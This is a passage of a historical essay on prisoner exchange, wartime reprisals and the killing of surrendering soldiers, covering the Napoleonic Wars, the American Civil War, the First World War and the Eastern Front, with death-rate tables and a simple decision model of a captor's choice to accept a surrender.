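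### Why exchange failed in the Napoleonic Wars

In September 1792 France's revolutionary government forbade the exchange of soldiers for money. The revolutionaries considered a soldier a member of the nation and found it unacceptable to put a price on him. Britain held far more French prisoners than France held British ones. Without money to cover the difference, the two countries informally exchanged three Frenchmen for one Briton during the 1790s. They never managed to put this rate into a formal agreement.

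The imbalance grew after war resumed in 1803. Duché puts the number of French prisoners brought to Britain at more than 120,000, while France held about 16,000 British prisoners in a typical year. Napoleon had also arrested hundreds of British civilians who were in France when war broke out. Britain refused to recognise them as prisoners of war, which made it harder to agree on whom to exchange.

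British and French negotiators tried again at Morlaix, in Brittany, in 1810. Napoleon wanted three Frenchmen in return for one Briton and two of Britain's Spanish or Portuguese allies. Britain feared that he would get his soldiers back and stop the exchange before releasing all the British prisoners. Byzantine and Abbasid officials had avoided this problem by exchanging one person each way at a time, but that method required roughly equal numbers. The talks failed, and even occasional exchanges ended that year.

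Gavin Daly's *Napoleon's Lost Legions* (2004) attributes the breakdown partly to Napoleon and partly to the legacy of the Revolution. Duché sees more continuity with earlier wars, in which unequal numbers of prisoners had already lengthened captivity. Britain's conduct partly supports her view. Britain spent about £6 million holding French prisoners between 1803 and 1815, and evidently thought this a reasonable price for keeping them out of Napoleon's forces.

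Parole also suffered, because a captor had less reason to trust an officer's promise when the officer's own ruler rewarded him for breaking it. The French general Charles Lefebvre-Desnouettes, whom the British captured in 1808, broke his parole in England and returned to France, and Napoleon then gave him a command in the invasion of Russia.

Most French prisoners in Britain survived, although many were held in overcrowded ships for years. Francis Abell's *Prisoners of War in Britain, 1756 to 1815* (1914) gives about 10,300 deaths among 122,000 prisoners between 1803 and 1814, or roughly 8%. Britain had the money to feed its prisoners, and France held enough Britons to retaliate if Britain did not.

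Spain's French prisoners fared far worse, although France held an estimated 50,000 Spanish soldiers. After the French surrendered at Bailén in 1808, Spanish authorities broke the terms of the surrender and put 9,000 men on prison ships off Cadiz. They later abandoned many of them on Cabrera, a barren island near Majorca, where about 40% died. In 1810 France retaliated against soldiers from Britain, Spain's ally, but the French survivors did not get home until 1814.

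### The Dix–Hill cartel

The American Civil War began in 1861, after southern slave states left the United States and formed the Confederacy. President Abraham Lincoln's government, the Union, at first avoided any prisoner agreement because signing one might imply that the Confederacy was a country.

The Union treated the crews of Confederate privateers, privately owned warships, as pirates. A court in Philadelphia convicted one of these sailors of piracy, which carried the death penalty. In November 1861 the Confederates chose captured Union officers by lot and announced that they would hang one for each sailor the Union executed. The Union backed down and held the sailors as prisoners of war.

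Confederate victories put more than a thousand Union soldiers in southern prisons, and their families and northern newspapers demanded exchange. On 22 July 1862 the Union general John Dix and the Confederate general D. H. Hill signed a cartel, whose text appears in Levie's *Documents on Prisoners of War*. They valued each rank in privates or common seamen:

| Army rank | Naval equivalent | Value in privates |
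|---|---|---:|
| General commanding in chief | Admiral | 60 |
| Major general | Flag officer | 40 |
| Brigadier general | Commodore | 20 |
| Colonel | Captain | 15 |
| Lieutenant colonel | Commander | 10 |
| Major | Lieutenant commander | 8 |
| Captain | Lieutenant or master | 6 |
| Lieutenant or ensign | Master's mate | 4 |
| – | Midshipman or warrant officer | 3 |
| Non-commissioned officer | Petty officer | 2 |
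| Private | Common seaman | 1 |

A side could recover a colonel and two army captains by returning 27 privates (15 + 6 + 6). The cartel required captors to release everyone on parole, rather than for payment, within ten days of capture if transport allowed. A paroled man went back to his own lines but could not fight, guard prisoners or garrison a fort until his side returned an equivalent in exchange.

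The cartel depended heavily on trust, because a side that had captured more men released its surplus prisoners in return for promises. The negotiators recognized this risk, so they made the cartel binding for the whole war regardless of which side held more prisoners, and agreed that disputes should not interrupt releases.

The cartel nearly emptied the prisons for a time. But Levie notes that, because both sides expected captivity to be short, they never agreed on how to treat prisoners while holding them. He adds that full compliance would have benefited the Union early in the war and the Confederacy later, but that neither side fully complied.

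### Black soldiers and the end of exchange

The Union began recruiting Black soldiers in large numbers after Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863. The Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, had already ordered his forces to hand slaves captured while bearing arms to the southern states, which could punish them as rebels. In May the Confederate Congress made the white officers of Black troops liable to execution. The Union stopped exchanging officers that month, and general exchange collapsed over the summer.

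The two sides also quarrelled over parole. After capturing Vicksburg, Mississippi, in July 1863, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant released about 29,500 Confederates on parole. The Confederacy soon declared many of them exchanged and returned them to duty, though the Union denied that it had received equivalent prisoners in return. The dispute gave Union leaders another reason to distrust the cartel, but the Confederacy had announced its policy on Black soldiers months earlier.

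On 30 July Lincoln threatened to execute a Confederate prisoner for every Union soldier whom the Confederates killed in violation of the laws of war, and to put one to hard labour for every Union soldier they enslaved. The Union army's new code of conduct, which the jurist Francis Lieber had drafted, also forbade distinctions of colour among prisoners.

The Confederacy never carried out the systematic executions it had threatened. A South Carolina court that tried four Black soldiers from Massachusetts ruled that it had no jurisdiction over them. Lincoln's order may have encouraged this caution. But Confederate troops still killed Black soldiers who tried to surrender, and the authorities returned some Black prisoners to slavery. A government could more easily deny responsibility for battlefield killings than for a public execution.

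Lorien Foote's *Rites of Retaliation* (2021) describes retaliation in the American Civil War as a ritual that both sides understood. A commander who thought the enemy had broken the customs of war wrote to demand an explanation, publicised the complaint and threatened hostages. This gave his opponent time to disavow the act or offer a settlement. In 1863, for example, the Confederates chose two Union captains to die because the Union had executed two Confederate officers for recruiting behind its lines. The Union threatened to hang a captured son of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee in return. Both sides relented, and all the hostages survived.

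In October 1864 the Union general Benjamin Butler learned that the Confederates were making Black prisoners dig fortifications under fire near Richmond, Virginia. He responded by putting Confederate prisoners to work under fire on a nearby canal. Lee soon withdrew the Black prisoners, and Grant told Butler to withdraw the Confederates. Each side could see what the other was doing and could stop at once, so neither had to trust the other for long.

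### Fort Pillow

On 12 April 1864 Confederate cavalry under Nathan Bedford Forrest stormed Fort Pillow, Tennessee, and killed many soldiers who were trying to surrender. About half of the roughly 600 soldiers in the garrison were Black. Nearly two-thirds of the Black soldiers died, compared with about a third of the white soldiers.

Lincoln's order seemed to require executions. In May he asked his cabinet for advice. Four members wanted to hold one Confederate prisoner hostage for each man murdered. The others preferred to punish only the killers, if the Union could catch them. Lincoln drafted an instruction to set hostages aside but did not carry it out, and the Union executed no prisoners for the massacre.

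Lincoln had already explained his doubts about retaliation to the Black abolitionist Frederick Douglass. As Douglass remembered their conversation, Lincoln could not bear to kill men for what others had done, and feared that retaliation would not end once it began. The first reason was moral and the second partly strategic, since the Confederacy held thousands of Union soldiers. Both were reasons not to retaliate, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to his decision.

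Lincoln did not execute Confederate prisoners in retaliation for the Fort Pillow massacre of April 1864. Confederate soldiers killed Black prisoners again that year, including at the battle of the Crater in July, and some Black troops took revenge. Yet executing prisoners might not have protected anyone, because Forrest's men at Fort Pillow had acted in the heat of an assault and the Confederate government denied that there had been a massacre.

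John Mosby, a Confederate cavalry commander, did carry out such a threat. After Union troops in Virginia executed several of his men in the autumn of 1864, he had seven Union prisoners chosen by lot for execution. Three died, and the others survived or escaped. Mosby then wrote to the Union general Philip Sheridan, offering to treat future prisoners decently if Sheridan's men did the same. The executions stopped. However, the prisoners Mosby chose had not killed his men, and he could not have known how Sheridan would respond.

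### Grant's case against exchange

By 1864 the Confederacy was running short of soldiers and wanted exchange more than the Union did. In April Grant, now commander of all Union armies, made exchange conditional on the Confederacy settling the dispute over the Vicksburg parolees and treating Black and white prisoners alike.

In August he gave Butler a military reason for refusing exchanges. He wrote that a released Confederate would return to the fighting at once, while those the Union held "amount to no more than dead men". He admitted that this was hard on Union prisoners, but thought that exchange would lengthen the war and cause more deaths at the front. In the terms used earlier, he judged *w* to be greater than *v*.

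Grant wrote this letter a year after exchange had collapsed, so it cannot explain the breakdown, but it raises the question of whether his demand for equal treatment had become a pretext. When Lee offered to exchange recently captured men in October 1864, Grant asked whether he would include Black soldiers. Lee refused to return those whom the Confederacy considered slaves, and Grant turned the offer down.

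In early 1865 the Confederacy finally agreed to include Black prisoners, and large exchanges resumed. This suggests that the Union's demand to include them was more than an excuse for stopping exchanges. But the Union had almost won by then, and returned Confederate prisoners could no longer do it much harm.

### Andersonville and the Union ration cuts

The end of exchange filled camps that neither side had designed for long captivity. The Confederates opened a prison at Andersonville, Georgia, in February 1864. By August it held about 33,000 men in an open stockade meant for 10,000, and their water came from a filthy stream. Many prisoners had no shelter except holes in the ground and scraps of cloth, although there were forests nearby. About 13,000 of the 45,000 men who passed through died, mostly of disease and malnutrition.

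The Confederacy was short of food, medicine and transport, and the guards also ate badly. Scarcity explains part of the death toll, but not why the prisoners had no barracks. After the war a Union military commission convicted the commandant, Henry Wirz, and the army hanged him.

Reports and photographs of starving men returned from Confederate prisons caused outrage in the North. In mid-1864 the Union secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, approved a cut of about a fifth in Confederate prisoners' rations. He justified the cut by saying that the new ration matched the Confederate army's official one, which Confederate soldiers often did not get. Officials later restricted what prisoners could buy or receive from home.

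This had little chance of improving conditions in southern prisons. The Confederacy could not easily produce more food just because its own soldiers were hungry in northern prisons. The Union had plenty of food, and after the war its prison office returned about $1.8 million in unspent prison funds to the Treasury. Scurvy and other diseases spread through the Union camp at Elmira, New York, where nearly 3,000 of some 12,000 prisoners died in a year.

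### Death rates in Union and Confederate prisons

The usual death figures come from the War Department, which supplied them to the historian James Ford Rhodes for a volume he published in 1904. Sources differ slightly on the number of Confederates captured, but not enough to affect the percentages.

| | Union soldiers | Confederate soldiers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Captured | 211,411 | about 462,600 |
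| Paroled on the field | 16,668 | 247,769 |
| Died in captivity | 30,218 | 25,976 |
| Deaths as a share of all captured | 14.3% | 5.6% |
| Deaths as a share of those not paroled on the field | 15.5% | 12.1% |

Over half of the captured Confederates received parole on the field, many of them probably when their armies surrendered in 1865, and never entered a prison. The first percentage includes them, which makes Confederate prisons look more than twice as deadly as Union ones. Leaving them out gives a fairer comparison and narrows the gap from 8.7 percentage points to 3.4. Rhodes also preferred this method.

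Even the second pair of rates understates the danger after exchange collapsed, because it includes men who spent only a few weeks in prison in 1862. Confederate records are also incomplete, so the true Union death rate was probably higher.

Historians disagree about how many of the prisoners' deaths were deliberate. Charles Sanders, in *While in the Hands of the Enemy* (2005), blames leaders on both sides for choices that they knew would harm prisoners. James Gillispie, in *Andersonvilles of the North* (2008), denies that the Union conspired to mistreat Confederates. He compares death rates in Union camps with those at a Confederate military hospital. That hospital had severe shortages, so a Union hospital would have been a better comparison, because the Union had ample supplies. The ration cut was certainly deliberate, but it is uncertain how many of the 25,976 Confederate deaths it caused.

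## Government reprisals against prisoners in the First World War

Armies took between seven and nine million prisoners in the First World War, far more than any government had planned for. Germany alone held about 2.4 million by the end of the war, according to *Prisoners of War (Germany)* (Jones and Hinz, 2014). More than 1.4 million of them were Russian and over half a million were French.

Treaties signed at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 required captors to treat prisoners humanely, feed them as well as their own troops, and not make them do work connected with the war. The treaties did not forbid reprisals against prisoners, which states banned only in 1929. Delegates in 1907 knew that reprisals were dangerous but considered them an essential deterrent, as Feltman recounts in *Justice Behind the Lines* (2025).

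### Death rates by captor

Estimates of the death rate in captivity vary widely, even for well-documented armies. Gorgolini (2015), in *Prisoners of War (Italy)*, accepts the usual figure for Italy of at least 100,000 deaths among 600,000 prisoners. Fornasin (2021), in *Italian prisoners who died during and after the First World War*, argues for between 57,000 and 73,000 deaths, even counting those up to 1925. That would lower the rate from about 17% to between 10% and 12%.

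The number of prisoners is also uncertain. 1914-1918-Online's *Prisoners of War (Belgium and France)* (2015) gives a maximum of 25,229 deaths among Germans in French hands. That is 6.4% of the highest estimate of prisoners, or 7.7% of the lowest. Italy reported 18,049 deaths among 477,024 Austro-Hungarian prisoners, which is under 4%. But it captured some 300,000 of these men in the last days of the war, and without them the rate is about 10%.

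| Captor | Prisoners | Estimated share who died | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Germany | French and British | 2–3% | Gorgolini |
| Germany | Russian | 5–6% | Gorgolini |
| Germany | Romanian | 29–30% | *Prisoners of War*; Gorgolini |
| Austria-Hungary and Germany | Italian | 10–17% | Fornasin; Gorgolini |
| France | German | at most 6–8% | 1914-1918-Online |
| Italy | Austro-Hungarian | 4–10% | Gorgolini |
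| Ottoman Empire | British soldiers from Kut, excluding Indians | 60% | *Prisoners of War* |

The soldiers in the last row surrendered at Kut, in present-day Iraq, in April 1916. They were already weak from a long siege when the Ottomans marched them north across the desert with little food.

### Submarine crews and British officers, 1915

In February 1915 German submarines began a campaign against merchant ships around Britain, often attacking without warning. Britain separated the submariners it captured after 18 February from its other prisoners. Winston Churchill, the navy minister, told Parliament in April that Britain held 39 of them. He said he wanted to brand their way of fighting as barbarous and stop it from becoming accepted (Hansard, 1915).

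The submariners' conditions were fairly comfortable. Two days after Churchill spoke, a junior minister said they exercised together, smoked, read books and ate the usual prisoners' rations. When a member of Parliament asked how their treatment differed, the minister could think only of their separation from other prisoners.

Germany protested through the American embassy and asked for an American inspection. It also locked up 39 British officers, as it had threatened. One wrote home that he was in a cell the size of a billiard table "all day and all night". The American ambassador in Berlin visited 22 of the officers and found them in clean single cells, with good food and two hours' exercise a day. Germany promised that, once American diplomats had inspected Britain's treatment of the submariners, it would copy that treatment exactly. It also promised to return the officers to ordinary camps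 when Britain did the same for the submariners.

In the House of Lords, Lord Parmoor warned that reprisals led to "a competition in brutality", and recalled Lord Newton's view that Germany would outdo Britain in it. On 9 June Churchill's successor, Arthur Balfour, announced that submariners would receive the same treatment as other prisoners. He still called the submariners' attacks "mean, cowardly and brutal", but left the question of personal guilt until after the war. Germany returned the officers to their camps by the end of the month. One member of Parliament complained that Germany had blackmailed Britain.

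Germany's demand was easy to meet because the submariners already lived much like other prisoners. American diplomats could also check whether each side had kept its word. But Britain did not achieve its aim, since German submarines kept attacking merchant ships. Germany restricted the attacks after one of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania* in May, but 1914-1918-Online's *Negotiating and Mediating Conduct of War* (2019) attributes this to international pressure led by the United States.

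### North Africa and the Eastern Front, 1916

France sent many of its German prisoners to North Africa in the first year of the war. Many caught malaria, and guards used punishments from the French colonial army, such as tying a man in a painful position and exposing parts of his body to the sun. In Morocco the French governor, Hubert Lyautey, had prisoners build roads in public view to show Moroccans how weak Germany was.

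Germany first retaliated by making French prisoners from intellectual professions drain marshes. In 1916, it sent 30,000 French prisoners to do hard labour in Courland, in present-day Latvia. It encouraged them to write to their families and to influential people in France, explaining that they were suffering because of the camps in North Africa.

The French government opened talks in August, with Spain as mediator, and reached a deal the next month. France agreed to move all its German prisoners from North Africa to mainland France, and Germany agreed to bring the French prisoners back from Courland to camps in Germany.

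Britain did not give in to a similar reprisal. In 1916 it began using German prisoners to load and unload ships in French ports. Germany retaliated by sending British prisoners from Döberitz, a camp near Berlin, to work in sub-zero temperatures behind the Eastern Front. Britain kept the Germans in the ports, and the British prisoners were still in the east in the winter of 1917.

The demands probably explain much of the difference. France could put its prisoners to work at home as easily as in Morocco, but Britain would have lost dock workers who were supplying its army. France was also in a weaker position to retaliate, because Germany held far more French prisoners than France held Germans.

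### Prisoners near the firing line, 1916–17

By 1916 both sides were using prisoners as labourers for their armies. Germany formed the first prisoner labour companies on the Western Front in 1915, using Russians. In October 1915 France declared itself free of all its international obligations on war work, after Germany was slow to answer a French protest about such work. France and Britain formed their own companies in 1916, and by late January 1917 the French companies held 22,915 Germans.

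Some German prisoners held by France worked under shellfire on the Verdun battlefield. Others worked eleven hours a day from a holding camp at Souilly, where dysentery broke out in December 1916. On 5 January 1917 the German high command demanded that France move its prisoners at least 30 km behind the front, and threatened reprisals if it did not.

France did not comply. On 21 January Germany ordered that all newly captured French soldiers, except officers and the wounded, be kept near the front without shelter and with very little food. They had to carry munitions and build fortifications under fire from their own side's guns. Germany did the same to British prisoners that spring, because Britain was also using prisoners near the front.

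The French government at first refused to yield, partly because its commander-in-chief, Robert Nivelle, wrongly told it that no Germans were working under shellfire. Then desperate letters arrived from the French prisoners, whom the Germans had again encouraged to write. On 27 March Nivelle learned that the cabinet, under public pressure, had decided to withdraw all the German workers to 30 km from the front. Britain also refused at first and later yielded. Jones (2010), in *A Very Modern Action*, emphasises that both governments overruled their generals. Germany halted the reprisals in May and had moved all the French victims away from the front by June.

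In these reprisals Germany publicised its abuse of prisoners so that the French and British publics would pressure their governments. This worked only because those governments cared about their captured men, or at least about voters who did. Germany could use Russian prisoners near the same front with less fear of an outcry in Russia.

France and Britain kept the 30 km rule for the rest of the war, but Germany did not. It captured over 70,000 British soldiers in the first weeks of its spring offensive of 1918 and sent most of them straight to labour companies at the front. Guards often beat them, and most received no food parcels. The press owner Lord Northcliffe demanded reprisals. Lord Newton, who by then headed the Foreign Office's prisoner committee, resisted. He may have objected partly on principle, but he had also said in 1915 that Britain would lose a contest of reprisals.

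### The agreements of 1917 and 1918

Enemy governments negotiated about prisoners throughout the war, usually through neutral states. They began exchanging small numbers of badly wounded men in 1915. From January 1916 France and Germany sent less severely wounded prisoners to Switzerland, where they lived in better conditions but could not return to the fighting. In July 1917 Britain and Germany agreed to send some prisoners to the Netherlands, including men with "barbed-wire disease", a mental illness that contemporaries blamed on long captivity.

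On 15 March 1918 France and Germany signed an agreement at Berne. It allowed ordinary soldiers and non-commissioned officers to go home if they were over 48 and had been prisoners for more than eighteen months. Officers who met the same conditions could go to Switzerland. Each side also promised to move new prisoners at least 30 km from the firing line, not to use them for war work, and not to mistreat them.

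A second agreement, on 26 April, allowed more prisoners to go home and set minimum standards for housing and sanitation. It also promised ordinary soldiers 2,000 calories a day, with extra food for manual workers. Germany allowed each prisoner to receive up to 2 kg of bread a week from home. The historian Alan Kramer estimates that French prisoners would have had perhaps twice as much food as German civilians if Germany had kept these promises.

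These agreements were possible partly because a 50-year-old or a man with tuberculosis was of little use to his army. In the terms used for the earlier cartels, the captor's loss *w* from returning such a man was small. The loss was larger for fit men, who could fight for the enemy if returned or work for the captor if kept. Germany kept its Russian prisoners even after making peace with Russia in March 1918, because it needed their labour.

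The armistice of 11 November 1918 required Germany to release all Allied prisoners at once, but the Allies kept their German prisoners. The next day France ordered 100,000 of them to the ruined battlefields of the north. By the spring of 1919, 270,000 were clearing the ground there and living in very poor conditions. Unexploded munitions killed some of them. France used these prisoners to press Germany to accept the Treaty of Versailles, and did not send the last of them home until 1920.

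France kept German prisoners 30 km from the front while Germany could retaliate, and sent them to the former front as soon as Germany no longer could. The repeated game predicts this change when only one side still holds prisoners. But France also had a new reason to use their labour, because it could not clear the battlefields until the fighting ended.

### Whether reprisals made captivity worse

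Heather Jones argues that reprisals made armies more brutal. The German reprisals of early 1917 were meant to shock, but she points out that by 1918 the beatings and malnutrition that had counted as reprisals a year earlier were commonplace for the German army's prisoners. In her view, the reprisals prepared the way for this by accustoming the army to treating prisoners more harshly.

It is hard to tell how much the reprisals contributed. Germany was also short of food and labour in 1918, and its army had captured tens of thousands of men in a few weeks. Conditions in French and British labour companies deteriorated only slightly by comparison. According to an H-Soz-Kult review of her 2011 book, Jones attributes this difference to civilian governments supervising the French and British armies much more closely. This suggests that reprisals were most dangerous where nobody outside the army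 could restrain it afterwards.

Reprisals could also spread to men who had nothing to do with the original complaint. In November 1915 a British military court in Cameroon sentenced a German sergeant, Fritz Pätzel, to death because his attendant was carrying expanding bullets, which the Hague rules banned. The British commander reduced the sentence to twenty years in prison. Pätzel's comrades said the bullets were for hunting.

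In December 1916 Germany moved two British officers to a fortress prison and accused them of possessing similar bullets. Britain then chose two German officers by lot and sent them to a naval prison. A senior British general recommended telling Germany that Britain would execute two Germans if Germany executed the two Britons. Feltman counts eight prisoners in all who went to prison because of the case, none of whom was involved in Pätzel's alleged offence.

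Yet Feltman also thinks that fear of retaliation protected prisoners from widespread abuse. Jones and Hinz similarly conclude that in Germany reciprocity did more to maintain basic standards than humanity or the new international law. Germany accepted neutral camp visits and allowed food parcels largely because German prisoners in Allied hands would receive the same benefits.

This is compatible with Jones's argument about brutality, because a reprisal could win better treatment for one army's captured men while making that army more willing to abuse the prisoners it held. The 1917 reprisals protected German prisoners from shellfire for the rest of the war but did not protect the British soldiers Germany captured in 1918.

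### Why Italian prisoners fared so badly

The Allied naval blockade made it difficult for Germany and Austria-Hungary to feed their prisoners. France, Britain and Belgium responded by sending their captured men food, medicine and clothing at public expense. The Italian government refused to do so, although it knew that Italian prisoners were starving.

Italy's official reason was that Austrian civilians would eat the food. But Gorgolini argues that Italian commanders wanted to blame their own failures on the captured men, and that the government used reports of the prisoners' suffering to discourage other soldiers from surrendering. About half of the Italian prisoners were captured after the defeat at Caporetto in October 1917. The foreign minister, Sidney Sonnino, then ordered that parcels to prisoners in Austria contain less food, and temporarily banned relief for those in Germany.

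Families and charities still sent parcels, but without state organisation many arrived late or not at all. Prisoners could count on fewer than 1,000 calories a day. An Italian medical officer reported that about 10,000 of the 14,000 Italians at Milowitz died in four months. In the summer of 1918 the Italian government finally agreed to send some wagonloads of crackers, but many arrived after the war had ended.

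Italian officers fared much better than enlisted men, and fewer than 3% of them died in captivity. The government had allowed their families to fund collective aid, which the Red Cross delivered. Officers also lived in better conditions and did not have to work, so the aid explains only part of the difference.

The Italian case supports the prediction that prisoners suffer when their own leaders do not value them, but the repeated-game model omits much of the reason the Italians suffered. They needed food from home more than they needed threats against the enemy. Italy held Austro-Hungarian prisoners and could have threatened reprisals against them, but a threat could not have produced food that Austria-Hungary did not have, just as the Union's ration cuts could not feed the prisoners at Andersonville.

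Russia also refused to send its prisoners food at state expense, because it thought sending food would help Germany. Yet the death rate among Russians in German hands was only 5–6%, well below even the lower estimates for the Italians. Many of the Russians worked on farms, where their employers often gave them extra food and treated them much like hired hands.

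## Killing soldiers who tried to surrender, 1914 to 1945

Food parcels and threats of reprisal could help only soldiers who reached a camp alive. According to Morrow, a prisoner is most likely to die between trying to surrender and reaching a holding area behind enemy lines. Almost every German who reached a British or American camp in the Second World War survived, but nobody knows how many Germans were killed while trying to surrender.

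Governments set the rules in camps, where officials could count the prisoners and ask what happened to those who disappeared. On the battlefield, a soldier who might have just seen a friend die had seconds to decide whether to shoot, and the man surrendering to him might be hiding a grenade. Usually only the soldier's own comrades saw what he did, and the enemy could not retaliate for a killing it never heard about. Morrow notes that soldiers who reported such killings commonly blamed unnamed others.

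### The captor's choice

A simple rule describes this choice. Let *v* be what a live prisoner is worth to the captor, *e* the cost of escorting him to the rear, *p* the chance that his surrender is a trick, and *L* the captor's loss if it is. If killing him counts as zero, accepting the surrender pays when

*v* > *e* + *pL*, or *p* < (*v* − *e*)/*L*.

With *v* = 5, *e* = 1 and *L* = 50, the captor gains from accepting a surrender only if *p* is below 8%. He should accept if he expects one surrender in twenty to be a trick, but not if he expects one in ten. If the prisoner is badly wounded and *e* rises to 4, the limit falls to 2%. Because the captor may lose his life, even a slight suspicion can outweigh the gain from taking a prisoner.

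An army usually values prisoners more than the soldiers who capture them do. Edele points out in *Take (No) Prisoners!*, a study of the Red Army, that the army and the nation benefit from taking prisoners, while the captor and his immediate comrades bear the risk and the work. If a prisoner is worth 5 to the army but only 1.5 to his captor, the captor should accept a surrender only when *p* is below 1%. At Agincourt, captors wanted their prisoners alive for ransom, but the king ordered the prisoners killed. By 1914 there was no ransom, and commanders were more often the ones who wanted prisoners.

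### Ferguson's two dilemmas

In a lecture, *You don't win wars just by killing people*, Ferguson argued that if victory in total war went to the side that killed more of the enemy, Germany should have won both world wars. His 2004 article *Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing in the Age of Total War* proposed that wars end when soldiers surrender in large numbers, and that soldiers surrender when they expect to survive surrendering. Dollery and Parsons (2007) explain and criticise his reasoning in *Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing*.

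In Ferguson's account, a soldier thinking of surrender compares the risk of fighting on with the risk that the enemy, or his own side, will shoot him for giving up. He also compares life at the front with life in a camp. Discipline, training and his army's culture may keep him from surrendering. The captor weighs a prisoner's usefulness, including any information he may give, against the trouble of escorting him and the risk that he is bluffing. Ferguson called this the captor's dilemma, because sparing the man endangers the captor, while killing him may stiffen enemy resistance and endanger the captor's whole army.

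Each side's choice affects the other's. Suppose 100 soldiers raise their hands and five are pretending. The chance of a trick is 5%, so accepting the surrender is the better choice under the first set of numbers. Then 60 of the sincere men hear a rumour that captors are shooting prisoners and decide to fight on. Now five of the remaining 40 are pretending, or 12.5%, and accepting is no longer the better choice. This spiral has a limit, because a false surrender is useful only against an enemy who normally accepts real ones.

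Ferguson thought the First World War ended fairly quickly because German soldiers felt able to surrender. He argued that in the Second, German and Japanese soldiers fought on long after they could hope to win, until the Allies used psychological warfare to encourage them to surrender.

Dollery and Parsons find the broad contrast plausible but think it explains less than Ferguson claimed. Hundreds of thousands of Germans surrendered to the western Allies in Tunisia and France. In the Pacific, the Americans had little success getting Japanese soldiers to surrender until the emperor announced Japan's defeat. They conclude that the argument fully fits only the Eastern Front.

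Dollery and Parsons also object to comparing the captor's choice with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players have the same two options. On the battlefield, one man chooses whether to fight or surrender, and the other chooses whether to kill or capture him. The two sides may swap roles in a later battle, so they describe two separate games. They accept a looser resemblance, because soldiers who protect themselves by killing prisoners can make the war longer and bloodier for both armies.

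Two governments that hold each other's soldiers can each try to deter abuse by threatening to retaliate, but a man who has dropped his rifle cannot. His comrades might avenge him later, but only if they learn of his death, and they would probably retaliate against someone who had no part in it.

### Surrender in the trenches

Dollery and Parsons suggest that repeated contact may explain why soldiers apparently killed fewer prisoners in the First World War. Opposing battalions sometimes faced each other for long periods and developed unspoken truces, which they passed on to the units that relieved them. The two sides had little time to develop such truces in the island battles of the Pacific.

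This explanation seems weak when applied to prisoners. Truces flourished in quiet sectors, but soldiers mostly took and killed prisoners during raids and attacks, when any truce had broken down. The British officer Robert Graves recalled in *Goodbye to All That* (1929) that nearly every instructor at his training camp knew of prisoners murdered on the way to the rear. The motives he heard included fear that the prisoners would overpower their escort (*pL*) and impatience with escorting them (*e*). He also heard of revenge for dead friends, and of jealousy that the prisoner was off to a comfortable camp in England. For a captor moved by revenge or jealousy, *v* could be negative, and he might kill a prisoner who posed no danger.

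Graves wrote that Canadian troops had the worst reputation for violence against prisoners. In *The Politics of Surrender* (2006), the historian Tim Cook examines their conduct and treats surrender as a hurried negotiation in which a man had to convince his attackers that he had stopped fighting. Timing mattered a great deal, because a machine-gunner who fired until the Canadians reached him and then surrendered was asking for mercy from men whose friends he had just shot. Yet the Canadians took more than 30,000 prisoners in the last hundred days of the war, so killing prisoners was far from their general practice.

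American soldiers in the Second World War felt the same anger at Germans who surrendered only at the last moment. Morrow points out that German military law forbade soldiers to surrender until they had used up their ammunition, so a German who obeyed it was more likely to enrage his captors. German soldiers often killed American prisoners who carried German belongings, because they assumed the Americans had killed the owners.

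The Allies captured about 385,000 Germans on the Western Front in the last four months of the First World War. Alexander Watson, in *Enduring the Great War* (2008), argues that junior officers led many of these men into captivity in organised groups. A group surrendering under an officer probably looks less like a trap than a lone man does, and would be harder to kill unnoticed. But these Germans were also exhausted and losing the war, so their surrender only modestly supports Ferguson's view that expected treatment was decisive.

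### How surrender spreads between battles

Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End?*, tested whether surrender in one battle makes it more likely in the next. Their data cover 597 battles in 82 conflicts between states from 1939 to 2011, with 1,720 entries, one for each army and opponent in each battle. They related the logarithm of the number of men who surrendered to surrenders earlier in the same war, giving recent ones more weight.

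When recent surrenders by the same army were one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, surrenders in the current battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.32). For earlier surrenders to the same opponent by other armies, the figure was 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31). When Lehmann and Zhukov gave more weight to nearby battles instead of recent ones, the figures fell to 0.23 and 0.19.

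They explain the pattern by what soldiers expect of one another. If a soldier's comrades are about to surrender, fighting on is dangerous and probably useless for him, and news of earlier surrenders makes him think they will. But the second result also fits Ferguson's argument, because soldiers could learn from other armies' surrenders that this enemy takes prisoners.

The link between surrenders in successive battles remained after Lehmann and Zhukov accounted for other explanations, including heavy losses and the armies' relative strength. But an unmeasured factor, such as a collapse in supplies, could still cause surrenders in several battles in a row. Their data are also a poor guide to killings at the moment of capture. A man shot as he raised his hands would normally be counted among the dead, so a low number of prisoners may mean that few men tried to surrender or that captors killed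 many who did.

### Signals from Stalin

Edele finds that the Red Army had no general policy of killing German prisoners. From the first weeks of the war, some commanders ordered their men to stop the killings because they made the Germans fight harder. Yet killings were frequent in 1941. Retreating units had trouble taking prisoners with them, so *e* in the rule above had become very large. An army staff officer recorded that December that a division had shot 100 prisoners on its commissar's orders, "in view of the complicated situation".

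On 6 November 1941 Stalin publicly called on the army to exterminate every German who had invaded the country. He left it unclear whether this included prisoners, but many political officers told their men that it did. The Soviet secret police registered an average of 108 prisoners a day in late August, 51 in September, and 27 from October to the end of the year. That last period includes five weeks before the speech, so the speech cannot explain the whole decline. But it also includes the Red Army's December offensive outside Moscow, and an advance normally increased the number of prisoners it took.

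Stalin reversed his message on 23 February 1942, announcing that the Red Army spared Germans who surrendered. The next month the army put a lieutenant on trial for shooting a prisoner who was being taken to interrogation. The number of Germans who reached the secret police's reception points equaled 30% of those missing in action in 1941, 40% in 1942 and 83% in 1944. Many of the missing had died in battle or of cold, so the Soviets did not murder everyone who never reached a reception point. The Red Army was also winning by 1944, which made prisoners easier to hold. Still, the change in orders probably saved lives.

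Orders and rewards did not persuade everyone to spare captives. Some soldiers at Stalingrad shot them even though they could have earned a reward for bringing them in. In January 1943, a Soviet unit near the city adopted a young German prisoner called Willie and shared its food with him. Then the men found the bodies of missing Soviet scouts, whom the Germans had stripped and doused with water in the freezing cold. They killed Willie in the same way. He was no threat and his captors had grown fond of him, so neither *p* nor *e* can explain his death.

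### Leave and ice cream in the Pacific

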